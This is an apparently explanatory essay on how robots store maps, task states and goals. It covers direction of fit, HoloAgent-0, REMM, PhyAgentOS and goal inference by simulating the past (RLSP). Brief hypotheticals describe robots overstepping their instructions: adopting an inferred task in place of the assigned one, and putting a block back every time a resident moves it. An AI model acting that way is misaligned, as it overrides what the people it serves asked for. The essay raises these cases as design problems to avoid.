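If the goal is to have the mug in the study, the shortest plan is to move right, pick up the mug, move left twice and put it down. If the goal is only to have the robot in the study, the plan is to move left once. The two plans begin in opposite directions, but the first four rows of the table are the same for both, so no program could choose the right first move from those rows alone.

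These are two of 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible goals, since any non-empty set of the 12 states could be a goal. That count excludes goals with several stages, and a more detailed map would increase it. A robot might still guess a likely goal from the scene, especially if someone has left a job half done, but it would need a rule that connects scenes with goals, which the map doesn't supply.

### From goals to world models, but not back

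*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof doesn't support the reverse claim, that a good enough world model comes with goals.

In their setting, an agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the largest number of subgoals the agent may have to complete in sequence. The agent also has a maximum failure rate, δ, relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

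The policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability in the environment. If the true probability is *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 14 percentage points for agents that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 4.5 points for depth 101. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore encode more accurate models.

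The proof extracts these probabilities by giving the policy either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's gripper succeeds in picking up a mug. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first, and then at most *k* of its next ten grasps must succeed, or it can turn right first, and then more than *k* must succeed. The robot's first turn shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. If the true success rate is 70%, the best policy turns right for every *k* up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. We can therefore estimate the success rate at about 7 in 10 from where the robot switches, without inspecting its internals.

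Richens and colleagues also tried extracting a model from agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted model still had a low average error.

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in a single step, which need not encode any transition probabilities. The proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment, but a household robot can't see a mug behind a cupboard door.

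*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this last assumption and extends the result to agents that choose some actions at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extension still defines goals by the real state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without a model of the underlying world. A robot that only had to make its camera view look tidy might therefore need no model of what is inside the cupboards.

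In both papers, the goal is an input to the policy, and the definition of the environment contains no goal or reward. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two help to determine the third. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from an environment and a policy, and their theorem derives the environment from a policy and its goals. A world model represents only the environment. The agent in the theorem also has to be good at many incompatible goals, and a single world model serves them all, so the model can't encode a preference for one of them.

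A map and a log of a robot's own actions together provide more evidence of its past goals than a map alone, because the log records part of its past policy. A capable reader might infer from both what the robot was trying to do on Monday. The inference could be wrong, since even a complete policy in one environment may fit several goals. A correct inference would still be a fact about Monday, which the robot could store without acting on it today.

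### One map in two robots

Imagine two identical flats, each with the blue mug in the top cupboard. A surveying robot in one flat and a cleaning robot in the other have maps that are identical byte for byte. The surveying robot has to keep its map accurate, while the cleaning robot has to return objects to their mapped positions. Then someone in each flat leaves the mug on the counter.

Two robots each have an entry that places a mug in the cupboard, and each finds its mug on the counter. The surveying robot changes its entry to "counter" and doesn't move the mug, while the cleaning robot keeps its entry and puts the mug back in the cupboard. The programs that read the entries made one a fact and the other an objective, since the entries themselves were identical when the robots found the mugs.

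The cleaning program is also stored on the robot, so if "memory" means everything on the robot's disk, the goal was already in memory. The harder question is whether a map and a log can carry a goal without such a program.

The cleaning robot doesn't treat its whole map as an objective, either. If someone knocks down a wall, it should correct the map rather than rebuild the wall. Entries in the same record can therefore have different roles, even for a single reader.

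The example also shows why one location field may not be enough. Suppose the cleaning robot sees the mug on the counter, but its battery runs out before it can move the mug. With only one field, the robot must either overwrite "top cupboard" with "counter" and lose the target, or keep "top cupboard" and lose track of where the mug is. It needs two fields, just as a thermostat needs both a set temperature and a measured one. Both may be 20 °C, but when someone opens a window, only the measured temperature should change.

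### Objections to direction of fit

Sobel and Copp argue that definitions like Smith's can't explain what beliefs and desires are. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead but still believes the road is dry, because the driver thinks the puddles are an illusion. The definition could handle this case by requiring that the person accept the perception as accurate, but it would then be circular, because accepting a perception as accurate is itself a belief.

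The problem with the puddles also arises for robots. DynaMem ignores depth readings from beyond 2 metres, so its map can stay the same even when a distant reading contradicts it, but that doesn't make the map a goal. The circularity matters less here because the mismatch test only has to sort a robot's records, not define belief. An engineer can check in the code which readings the software accepts, then create a mismatch that it will register. This is harder when a large language model reads the records, because nobody can look up a threshold at which it accepts that the mug has moved.

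Some of their other examples show how to apply the test more carefully. Fred is sure it won't rain, even though he admits that the black clouds make it look as if it will. His belief survives contrary evidence, but that doesn't make it a wish. Likewise, a robot whose record stays unchanged has an objective only if it also acts to remove the mismatch. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers but switches teams whenever they start losing, so her desire disappears just when, by Smith's definition, it should last. Similarly, a target that a robot deletes after three failed attempts was still an objective during those attempts.

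A desire can also fade because a person becomes content without what they wanted. The equivalent for a robot might be a resident saying that the mug is fine on the counter. The tester should therefore move the mug without giving any new instructions.

The test can also miss an objective if the robot is broken. A cleaning robot with a jammed arm may neither move the mug nor change the mug's entry in memory. Anscombe's wording handles this case better because she asked where the mistake lies, which here is in the robot's performance. Sobel and Copp object to definitions based on where the mistake lies, too. They argue that these definitions assume that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied, which is the distinction the definitions were meant to explain. For a robot, the designers' specification can determine what counts as a mistake, so we can use Anscombe's wording without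 a general theory of desire.

Archer's *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* raises a different problem. Assumptions and fantasies represent things as being a certain way, as beliefs do, but nobody has to revise them when they are false. Robots store assumptions whenever they simulate a plan. If the simulator's record puts the mug in the sink while the real mug is on the counter, the robot may have no reason to change either one. The record would rightly fail the mismatch test, but it isn't a record of the current world either.

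Archer proposes that direction of fit depends on which inferences an attitude supports. "The office door is shut" and "if the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away" together imply that Professor Smith is away, but the command "shut the office door!" implies nothing about the professor. This suggests a second check for robots, which is to ask the robot to fetch the mug and see whether its planner uses "top cupboard" as a premise about where the mug is now. If the robot plans to open the cupboard, it is treating the entry as a fact. If it plans to look for the mug elsewhere so that it can later put it in the cupboard, it is treating the entry as a target. The check works even if the robot never carries out the plan.

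### Records that describe and direct at once

The examples so far assume that each use of a record either describes the world or directs action. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations do both. When a hen finds food, it makes a call that describes where the food is and directs its chicks to come and eat. The chicks presumably come without first forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion.

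Millikan regards these dual representations as more primitive than separate facts and goals. An animal that stores pure facts must combine them with goals to use them. A planner such as SayPlan does this when it combines a graph with an instruction. A simpler robot could skip that step by having a detector trigger a movement directly.

Maps can contain dual representations too. There is evidence that a honeybee has an inner map and marks the location of nectar on it after another bee's dance. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, then on Millikan's account the mark both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee to collect it. The mark is directive because it has only this one use, even though it might look like any other entry on the map.

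Millikan extends this to perceived opportunities for action, arguing that representing what an animal can do is pointless unless the animal sometimes does it. Extending it to a robot's list of affordances seems to go too far, because the list may serve only to rule out impossible plans, as in SayPlan's simulator. A data field that bars the robot from a room also limits its plans without giving it a task.

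In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that on Millikan's theory every representation would have to both describe and direct, so there would be no pure facts or pure goals. In that theory, every representation stands between a producer and a consumer, much as a stored record stands between a writer and a reader. The representation describes the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed, and it directs the response it is supposed to produce.

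One reply is that a record stops directing when it is no longer tied to a particular behaviour. The belief that an umbrella is in the cupboard can help someone stay dry or work out whether a friend has returned it. Artiga answers that such a belief still has a definite set of uses, however broad, and that the theory relies on this set to determine what the belief describes. Millikan has since replied that the whole argument misunderstands the theory.

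The mismatch test doesn't depend on who is right. Artiga allows that a record with many uses may be much less specific in what it directs than a record tied to a single response. A mug's position can help a robot fetch the mug, wash it, avoid knocking it over or answer a question about it. Even if the position "directs" the robot to do any of these, it doesn't determine which one. The dispute matters more for a record with only one use.

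### The charging dock and the usual place

The position of a charging dock may be such a record. Suppose the robot uses it only to drive to the dock when its battery is low, much as the bee uses the nectar mark. While the robot is out, someone moves the dock 2 metres. The robot drives to the old position, finds nothing, searches the room and stores the new position. It doesn't move the dock back, so by the mismatch test the position is a record of world state.

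But when the battery is low, the stored position also differs from the robot's own position, and the robot removes that mismatch by moving. The test gives two answers because there are two conditions, "the dock is here" and "the robot is here when its battery is low", so anyone applying it has to specify which one they mean. The second is a standing objective that comes from the low-battery rule. If an engineer deleted that rule, the dock's position would stay in memory but would no longer cause the robot to move.

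An object's "usual place" is harder to classify. Suppose a robot has found the mug on a hook by the sink in 8 of 10 sightings, and now finds it on a desk. A robot that uses the record only to search for things will change the count to 8 of 11 and leave the mug there. A tidying robot may update the count in the same way and then put the mug back on the hook. The count is a fact, because the robot revises it to fit new evidence. The hook is also a target, but only because the tidying program treats the most common location as one. If the robot then counts the mug on the hook as another sighting, the record becomes 9 of 12, and the robot's own tidying has made the hook look more usual.

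A record of the world is easier to mistake for a record of a goal when it is a sentence. Millikan gives the example of telling a child "we don't eat peas with our fingers", which describes what people do and directs the child to do the same. "The mug goes on the hook" can also do both. A robot might write that sentence as a summary of where it has seen the mug, and a language model might later read it as a rule for tidying up. The robot would then start moving the mug, although nobody had asked it to and the sentence in its memory had not changed.

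## Which robots store their goals explicitly, and for how long?

A robot is less likely to mistake a description for an instruction if it stores its goals separately from its map. Several recent systems do this with a task state, which records the goal and the progress made toward it. A task state may survive an interruption, a restart of the robot's software, or an unrelated instruction. In most of the systems below, it survives only an interruption.

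### HoloAgent-0's two memories

HoloAgent-0, a system by Zhou and colleagues, stores its current goal in temporal memory, along with the steps still to do and what has gone right or wrong so far. A separate spatial memory holds the rooms, objects and positions.

When a person gives an instruction, a language model turns it into a graph of skills, such as "move to the kitchen" and "pick up the mug", with the order and preconditions of each. The software stores this graph in temporal memory, along with the parsed instruction, the pending sub-goals and any unresolved references, such as which mug the person meant. For each skill the robot starts, the software adds the command, the status reports, and any failures, retries or user clarifications. When part of the task ends, it adds a short summary of the final state, the objects that changed, and the recovery strategy that worked or failed.

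Suppose someone blocks the hallway while the robot is fetching the mug. Once the way is clear, the planner can read the pending sub-goals from temporal memory, look up the mug's position in spatial memory, and continue without a new instruction. Zhou and colleagues say the design is meant to allow this, but they didn't test it separately.

In simulated homes it had not seen before, HoloAgent-0 found the requested kind of object 82.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for FSR-VLN, the earlier navigation system it builds on. In real apartments, HoloAgent-0's first choice of destination brought the robot within 1 metre of the goal in 97.7% of trials, versus 92.0% for FSR-VLN. Each trial began with a new goal, so these results don't show whether a stored goal can survive an interruption.

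### Waiting for a missing key

*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) demonstrates this on a two-armed desktop robot. The robot doesn't move around a home, but its task state would work the same way on one that did. The model that controls the arms has no memory, so a planner stores the task state as a pair (*q*, *R*). The current subtask, *q*, is given to the arm model as its instruction, and *R* is the list of remaining subtasks.

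Every half second, a vision-language model describes the last two seconds of video. A second component combines these descriptions into events, stores them with a few images, and decides whether the planner needs to reconsider. If so, the planner can continue the subtask, move on to the next one, wait, or write a new plan.

In one demonstration, a robot was told to put a key in the bottom drawer and close the drawer. A person took the key away after the robot opened the drawer but before it grasped the key. The planner kept the subtask and waited. When the key was returned, the robot put it in the drawer and finished the task. This single qualitative demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how often.

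Another demonstration shows a limit of this task state. The robot had to put several objects in the bottom drawer and close it. After it had put the key there and started on a screwdriver, a person moved the key to the middle drawer. The system stored this event, but the screwdriver subtask was still possible, so the robot carried on and closed the bottom drawer without the key in it. When the user later asked for the key, the planner retrieved the event and made a plan to get the key from the middle drawer.

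The memory of the event therefore lasted into the next instruction, but the goal of having the key in the bottom drawer stopped affecting the robot once it marked that step as done. By the mismatch test, having the key there was no longer a goal, because the robot updated its record and left the key where it was.

### Taking back a "done" mark

*REMM* (Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task state in which a finished step can be reopened. The system keeps a permanent log of what happened and a separate, revisable set of facts that current evidence supports. It links each "done" mark to the facts that justify it.

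Suppose a robot has to use a bowl to carry a block to a tray. REMM stores "the block is in the bowl" and "the bowl is on the tray", and derives "the block is on the tray". It marks the transport as done and records the block's place in the bowl as supporting evidence. If someone then takes the block out, REMM replaces the first fact and withdraws everything that depends on it, including the "done" mark, but keeps the fact that the bowl is on the tray. It treats the block's location as unknown, because the block may have landed on the tray. The robot then has to look for the block before repairing the task.

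REMM then adds a repair to its queue. If the repair involves the same objects as the current step, it comes next; otherwise, it goes to the end. REMM never interrupts a movement to make a repair.

REMM accepts a visual change only if two separate observations agree and the confidence is at least 0.8. Failing to detect an object never counts as evidence that it has moved, since something may be hiding it. These rules prevent some unnecessary repairs but can delay necessary ones.

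The researchers ran 51 trials on a real robot. They compared REMM with the same arm-control model without REMM, and with an adapted version of HiMe, the editable text memory. In the first kind of task, a person disturbed objects that the robot was transporting or had already placed. In the second, the robot had to remember a demonstrated order after the cues were covered, sometimes with disturbances as well. In the third, it had to find an object under one of several shuffled cups. The table shows how many trials each system completed in full.

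| Task | No added memory | Adapted HiMe | REMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport with disturbances | 0 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Remembering an order | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Finding the hidden object | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Total | 0 of 18 | 2 of 16 | 10 of 17 |

REMM also got further through the tasks it didn't complete. Average progress on disturbed transport was 91%, compared with 57% for the better of the other two systems. On remembering an order it was 70%, compared with 43%.

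The transport trials are the best evidence that REMM can reopen finished steps. The cup trials account for four of REMM's ten completions but test only whether the robot can keep track of a hidden object. In the transport trials, REMM made the right decision about the repair in all nine cases, but the robot completed only five, so some failures probably came from carrying out the repair. People nudged a block in one of the ten completions and helped pick up a strawberry in another.

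The robot trials by Senthilkumaran and colleagues don't show that the links between facts and "done" marks are necessary, because they compared complete systems that also differed in how they perceived the scene and chose instructions. The researchers describe a simpler alternative, which could recheck every finished step against the latest facts before choosing the next action.

### Surviving a restart

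A task state held only in a program's working memory disappears if the robot loses power. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps its task state in readable text files. SESSIONS.md lists jobs, and ENVIRONMENT.md describes the surroundings. A supervising program takes pending jobs from SESSIONS.md, runs them and writes back the results. Since the list is on disk, a job that was pending when the power failed should still be there when the robot restarts. A resident could also open the file and see which jobs the robot has yet to do.

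A restarted robot also needs to avoid repeating actions it has already taken. If its software sends a command to deliver a message and crashes before receiving confirmation, sending the command again may deliver the message twice. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) gives each request an identity, so that a repeated request returns the existing record instead of starting a second action. After a crash, this works only if the software that performs the action can also recognise the duplicate.

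RegenHarness stores the original goal with its subgoals, completion conditions, safety limits and retry limits. It separates the robot's observations from accepted progress. For example, a position reading is an observation, while "the robot has reached the storage area" counts as progress only after a check. This matters most when you can't tell from the final state whether the robot did the task, as with the T-shirt that was washed and put back on the bed. In one of the researchers' cases, a robot travels a circuit and ends where it began, so only a record of the journey can show that it completed the circuit.

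Robots that follow a fixed workflow can use a simpler method. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) explains that the program running the workflow can save its place in the workflow and the status of each activity when interrupted, then restore them later. But if a resident washes the last plate while the robot is off, the robot may try to wash it again unless it checks the sink before resuming.

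### After an unrelated instruction

A task state could also last longer than the instruction that created it. Suppose a robot has left the washing-up unfinished and is asked the next morning for a pair of glasses. To finish the washing-up, it has to keep that goal active during the new task or return to it afterwards.

The survey by Qin and colleagues includes nine systems that keep memory across episodes, and most of them store experience rather than goals. Robo-Cortex stores the results of checking imagined actions against real observations, and EEAgent stores reflections on earlier successes and failures. MeCo reuses solutions to similar tasks for several robots, and CMMR-VLN keeps images and text from earlier navigation. BATON records the starting conditions for its skills, and World Action Agent keeps skills, procedures and reference images. MEMORA records places, objects, activities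 and inferred knowledge. ARMS keeps structured records of events, and HoloAgent-0 keeps its spatial memory and task history.

Most of the systems that the survey describes as tracking unfinished work lose their memory when an episode ends. These include HiMe, which keeps a list of subtasks with a status for each; Mimir, which separates task memory from world memory; and NavMCP, which keeps a list of unresolved goals. HoloAgent-0 is the main exception, which stores pending sub-goals and keeps its memory across episodes. But its published tests don't include returning to an old goal after an unrelated instruction.

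This division is partly deliberate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that a robot track its progress and previous attempts within an episode. For memory kept across episodes, it lists what the robot has learned about the environment, the user's preferences and its own body, but not progress on a task.

*NavHarness* (2026) describes in detail what happens between two tasks. The model controlling the robot can request to close a task, but a separate program, the orchestrator, decides whether to close it. The orchestrator then obtains a final verdict, reads any handover note, and adds a record of the task to a log. It also updates the stores of named places and past experience, and can save the map. If the robot uses up its allowance for the task, the orchestrator follows the same procedure, even without a handover note. The next instruction points the model to the new records.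 The unfinished goal therefore survives as a description of what happened, but the new instruction sets the robot's active goal.

### Standing roles and stored commitments

Some robots have goals that don't come from individual instructions. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, built ProAgent, which watches a scene and decides when to help. It receives a role, with permissions and limits, that applies to every decision. This role is an explicit standing goal, although it doesn't specify which events will need a response.

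In 60 tests with a small robot called Reachy Mini, ProAgent worked from standing responsibilities without being told when to act. Its average completion scores were between 0.85 and 0.91 out of 1 across the three task categories. In separate video tests, it timed its responses less well with only a broad role (an F1 score of 33.5%) than with a specific objective (42.4%).

A broad role isn't enough for an assistant to keep track of a particular unfinished job. Yang and colleagues propose storing a record of each commitment, but they haven't built this yet. The record would link the evidence that started the task, the person or device responsible, the condition that counts as completion, and the next observation that matters. In their example, a cooking assistant has reminded the user about a pot on the stove. The record should let the assistant distinguish a pot that still needs attention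 from one the user has already removed, even though it gave the same reminder in both cases.

For the interrupted washing-up, the evidence might be the resident's instruction and an image of three dirty plates. The robot would be responsible, the completion condition would be that all three plates are clean, and the next observation would be of the sink, after the robot had charged. If the resident started washing the plates, responsibility in the record could pass from the robot to the resident, and the robot would have no reason to join in.

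The table shows how long each system is meant to keep its goals. For several systems, the evidence is a description of the design, not a test of whether the goals persist.

| System | What it stores about goals | How long the goal lasts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meituan-Robotics-0* | Current and remaining subtasks | Through an interruption | One demonstration |
| REMM | "Done" marks and a queue of repairs | Through disturbances during a task | 17 robot trials |
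| HoloAgent-0 | Intent, skill graph and pending sub-goals | Through an interruption | Design |
| PhyAgentOS | Pending jobs in a file | Through a restart | Design |
| RegenHarness | Goal, subgoals and accepted progress | Through a restart | Design |
| NavHarness | Verdict and handover note | Until the task closes, then only as a record | Design |
| ProAgent | Standing role | As long as someone supplies the role | 60 robot tests of responses, not of persistence |

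### Who closes a stored goal?

A robot that keeps a goal after an episode ends needs a way to close it. The most obvious reason to close a goal is success, but designs differ in how they determine success. In PhyAgentOS, a separate verifier judges whether each job succeeded, failed or needs a new plan. RegenHarness rechecks the original goal after the robot has completed every subgoal, instead of relying on the planner's report that it has finished. This guards against closing a goal too early. But if the resident washes the plates and puts them in a cupboard, a robot that checks only the sink may never find the evidence it needs to close the goal.

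Limits on time or attempts can stop a robot from trying forever. RegenHarness sets deadlines for long actions and limits the number of retries. Among the systems that Qin and colleagues describe, a drone planner called PEACE also allows a fixed number of retries, and one grasping robot tries again only if its gripper is empty. These rules end an attempt but don't always end the goal. A robot that has used up its retries might drop the job, ask a person, or leave it pending for tomorrow. Similarly, the key demonstration doesn't show what the waiting robot would do if the key never came back.

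People also need to be able to cancel a goal. Research on language-model agents defines this more precisely than most of the robot papers do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) defines a commitment by who owes what to whom, what triggers it, when it applies, and what releases the agent from it. For example, a robot might owe a resident clean plates once its battery is charged, until 10 p.m. or until the resident tells it to leave them. Yang and colleagues don't include a deadline or a release condition in their proposed fields, but they do argue that a robot's permitted actions should change when someone withdraws consent. A deadline would also restore some of the protection that Drexler expects from tasks that end.

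Later instructions can change a stored goal without mentioning it directly. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents remember to do things later, and stores each intention as a label, a trigger and an action. In the version printed in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), some cues cancel, replace or reschedule a task, and the agent has to follow the most recent instruction. A household robot would have to do the same if a resident asked for clean plates by dinner and later mentioned that everyone was eating out.

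Expiry matters more when a robot can reopen finished goals. REMM can withdraw a "done" mark if someone moves a block, which is useful while the robot is still working on the task. If those marks stayed active for weeks, a request to move a block once would become a standing objective to keep it there, and the robot would put the block back every time a resident moved it, even if the resident wanted it elsewhere.

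## Can unfinished work tell a robot what to do next?

When a robot loses its task state, the half-finished work is still there. Suppose a robot restarts in a dining room after a power failure, with its map intact but no record of its task. The table has four chairs, and two of the places have a plate, cutlery and a glass. The robot may have been setting the table for four, may have finished setting it for two, or may have been clearing up after a meal for four.

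### Three explanations for a half-set table

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | table) = P(table | goal) × P(goal) / P(table)

P(goal) is how likely each goal was before the robot looked at the table. For a family of four, suppose this was 50% for setting four places, 15% for setting two and 35% for clearing.

P(table | goal) is the chance of finding exactly two places set if the robot had that goal. We assume the power was equally likely to fail at any stage, including before the first step and after the last. Setting for four has five stages, from no places to four, and clearing has the same five in reverse, so the chance is 1/5 for each. Setting for two has three stages, so its chance is 1/3.

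Multiplying gives 0.10, 0.05 and 0.07, which add up to 0.22. Dividing each product by 0.22 gives the second column of the table below. The last two columns each add one more observation. The chance of finding two clean plates stacked nearby is 60% if the robot was setting for four, and 10% otherwise. The chance of finding a warm, half-empty serving dish is 60% if the robot was clearing, and 5% otherwise. All these figures are invented.

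| Goal | Before looking | Two places set | Also two clean plates nearby | Also a warm, half-empty dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set for four | 50% | 45% | 83% | 10% |
| Set for two | 15% | 23% | 7% | 5% |
| Clear the table | 35% | 32% | 10% | 85% |

Setting a table for four and clearing it go through the same stages in opposite order, so counting the places leaves their relative odds at 50 to 35. A dated log can distinguish them. If the log shows a bare table ten minutes earlier, the robot can't have been clearing it, and the probabilities become 67% for setting four places and 33% for setting two.

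The result also depends on the household. If two people live in the flat and the starting probabilities are 10%, 55% and 35%, setting for two becomes the most likely goal for the same table, at 67%.

### Inferring a goal and adopting it

The 83% is an estimate of what the robot was doing before the power failed. The robot could store that estimate and still leave the table alone.

The robot needs a rule for acting on the estimate. For example, it could finish the job if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. If finishing correctly brings benefit *b* and finishing wrongly does harm *c*, it should go ahead when the probability of being right exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a mistake is four times as bad as a success is good, the threshold is 80%, so the robot would finish the table at 83% but not at 45%.

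For the robot to be right, someone must also still want the table set. If there is a 10% chance that the family has changed its plans, the probability that the robot is right falls from 83% to about 75%, below the threshold. The robot could then ask someone. Neither the map nor the log contains *b*, *c* or the rule.

A current instruction avoids most of this problem. In *TaskGround* (2026), a language model receives a household request and the relevant part of a scene graph. It lists the final states the request implies, such as a lamp being on or an object being inside a container, but only those that differ from the current state. If someone asked the robot to set a table for four, it could see from the half-set table which places were missing, and it would know from the request that it should set them.

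### Simulating the past

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), a general method for inferring goals from the state of a room. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so the present state is evidence of what they want.

In the examples, a person called Alice acts in a room for *T* steps before the robot arrives and observes the present state, *s*₀. A list of weights, θ, describes what Alice wants, with one weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features. The probability of the present state is then

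*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(*s*₋T) ∏ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, θ) *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The sum covers every history of states and actions that ends in *s*₀. For each history, the formula multiplies the probability of its starting state by the probability of each step. Here π is the probability that Alice chooses an action if her weights are θ, and *P* is the probability that the action leads to the next state. RLSP assumes that Alice usually picks the best action when it is much better than the others, and picks almost at random when the actions are about equally good. It then searches for the θ that best explains *s*₀, given a prior over the weights.

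Suppose Alice can cross a room by two equally short routes, one of which would break a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the safe route half the time, so the vase has a 3% chance of surviving five crossings. If she does care and takes the safe route 99% of the time, it has a 95% chance. An intact vase after five crossings is therefore strong evidence that she cares about it.

### What the robot inferred in the tests

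Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small simulated grids. In the room example, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but doesn't mention the vase on the shortest path. RLSP infers from the intact vase that Alice dislikes broken vases, so the robot walks around it. It also infers that Alice slightly likes carpets, but only because most paths to her own door happen to cross them.

The researchers compared RLSP with three other methods. One followed only the stated reward. Another also penalised any change in the room's features, and the third penalised actions that made other states harder to reach.

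| Test | Stated reward only | Penalise changes | Penalise lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without being asked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train powered when asked | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Keep the train powered without being asked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

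RLSP failed the last test because Alice would have had no reason to go near that vase, so finding it unbroken was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot wasn't given Alice's starting position, it considered more possible routes, including some past the vase, and succeeded.

The apple test comes closest to restarting unfinished work. The stated reward was zero, so the robot had no instruction. It observed two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice valued apples in the basket, and picked more. This worked even when the robot didn't know the basket had started empty, although it then inferred a weaker preference.

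The robot picked apples because its software adopted the inferred preference as a goal, adding the inferred reward to the stated one and choosing actions to maximise the total. Without that addition, the robot could have drawn the same conclusion about Alice and not acted on it.

Shah and colleagues question whether a robot should adopt tasks in this way, since it might do an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language account of the work, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) say that the robot should ideally notice when the two rewards conflict and ask Alice what to do. They also suggest separating what Alice wants to keep unchanged from the task she was doing. A robot could then adopt only the first part, so it would avoid breaking the vase but not take over Alice's errand.

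### Why unfinished work is a hard case for RLSP

RLSP treats the present state as the end of Alice's efforts, so the inferred reward is likely to rank that state highest. This often gives the robot a reason to leave everything as it is, which makes sense for an intact vase. But if Alice is only halfway through setting a table, RLSP would treat the half-set table as the one she wanted.

The apples were an exception because each apple in the basket added to the reward, so more were always better. But such a reward doesn't specify how many are enough. If each place setting added to the reward, the robot would finish setting the table for four, but it would also set a fifth place if it found another chair.

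The assumed length of the past, *T*, matters too. If *T* is too short, almost any goal could explain the few steps Alice took. If it is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid but gets worse at inferring tasks, because someone who collected only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples very much. Similarly, a table that has been half set for two days is evidence that nobody wants four places. That inference may be right if someone gave up on dinner, but not if the robot's battery failed and it has been off ever since.

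The published method also assumes that the robot knows how its surroundings work and that a person has chosen the right features by hand. Shah has acknowledged that slight errors in either can produce large errors in the inferred reward. If the robot's model omits that dust settles by itself, for example, it could infer that Alice wants dusty vases. Shah also describes a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house and concludes that she likes having boxes in her living room. The boxes are part of an unfinished job, but RLSP would treat them as the result she wanted.

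### The 2021 extension

RLSP has to evaluate every possible history, which is feasible only in small grids. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which samples plausible histories by simulating backwards from the present. One learned model predicts the action that led to a state, and another predicts the state before that action. A third network learns the features, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

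For each sampled history, the software simulates forwards from the same starting point, using the current guess about what the person wants. It then compares the features of the two simulations. If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase will be intact in the backward history but broken in the forward simulation, so the software lowers the reward for broken vases.

In one test in a physics simulator, Deep RLSP learned from a single state of a running two-legged "cheetah". Its behaviour scored 4,591 on average, compared with 13,236 for a policy trained on the real reward. With ten states, it scored 6,917.

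Given a single observed state, a simpler method that ignored history and rewarded similarity to that state scored 6,466. When the cheetah had to run backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730. Deep RLSP did better at keeping a pendulum upright, scoring 303 out of 1,000 while the simpler method scored 6. Deep RLSP also learned from one state to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, although the cheetah sometimes fell over.

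These states include each joint's speed as well as its position, which makes the inference easier because a cheetah's joint speeds can show which way it is running. But the plates on a half-set table aren't moving, so the robot would need an earlier observation, or a clue such as the stack of clean plates, to work out whether the table was being set or cleared.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a state can't reveal everything a person wants. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to tidy it, the mess doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. Their method also assumes that one person produced the state, but in a family, one person may have set the table while another started to clear it.

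### Continuing work without a stored goal

Insects can continue unfinished work without inferring what anyone wanted. In *stigmergy*, the trace of one action prompts the next. A nest-building insect may follow rules of the form "when the structure is in state X, do Y". As *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* explains, an insect can then leave or join the work at any stage and still do the right thing next.

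The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term "stigmergy" to explain how termites build. According to *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, the chance that a termite picks up or drops a pellet of building material depends on cues at that spot, such as the shape of a growing pillar or a chemical signal. Researchers still disagree about the exact cues, and termites also use some individual memory. Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1999), in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, describe how an insect colony can look from outside as if it had a central coordinator.

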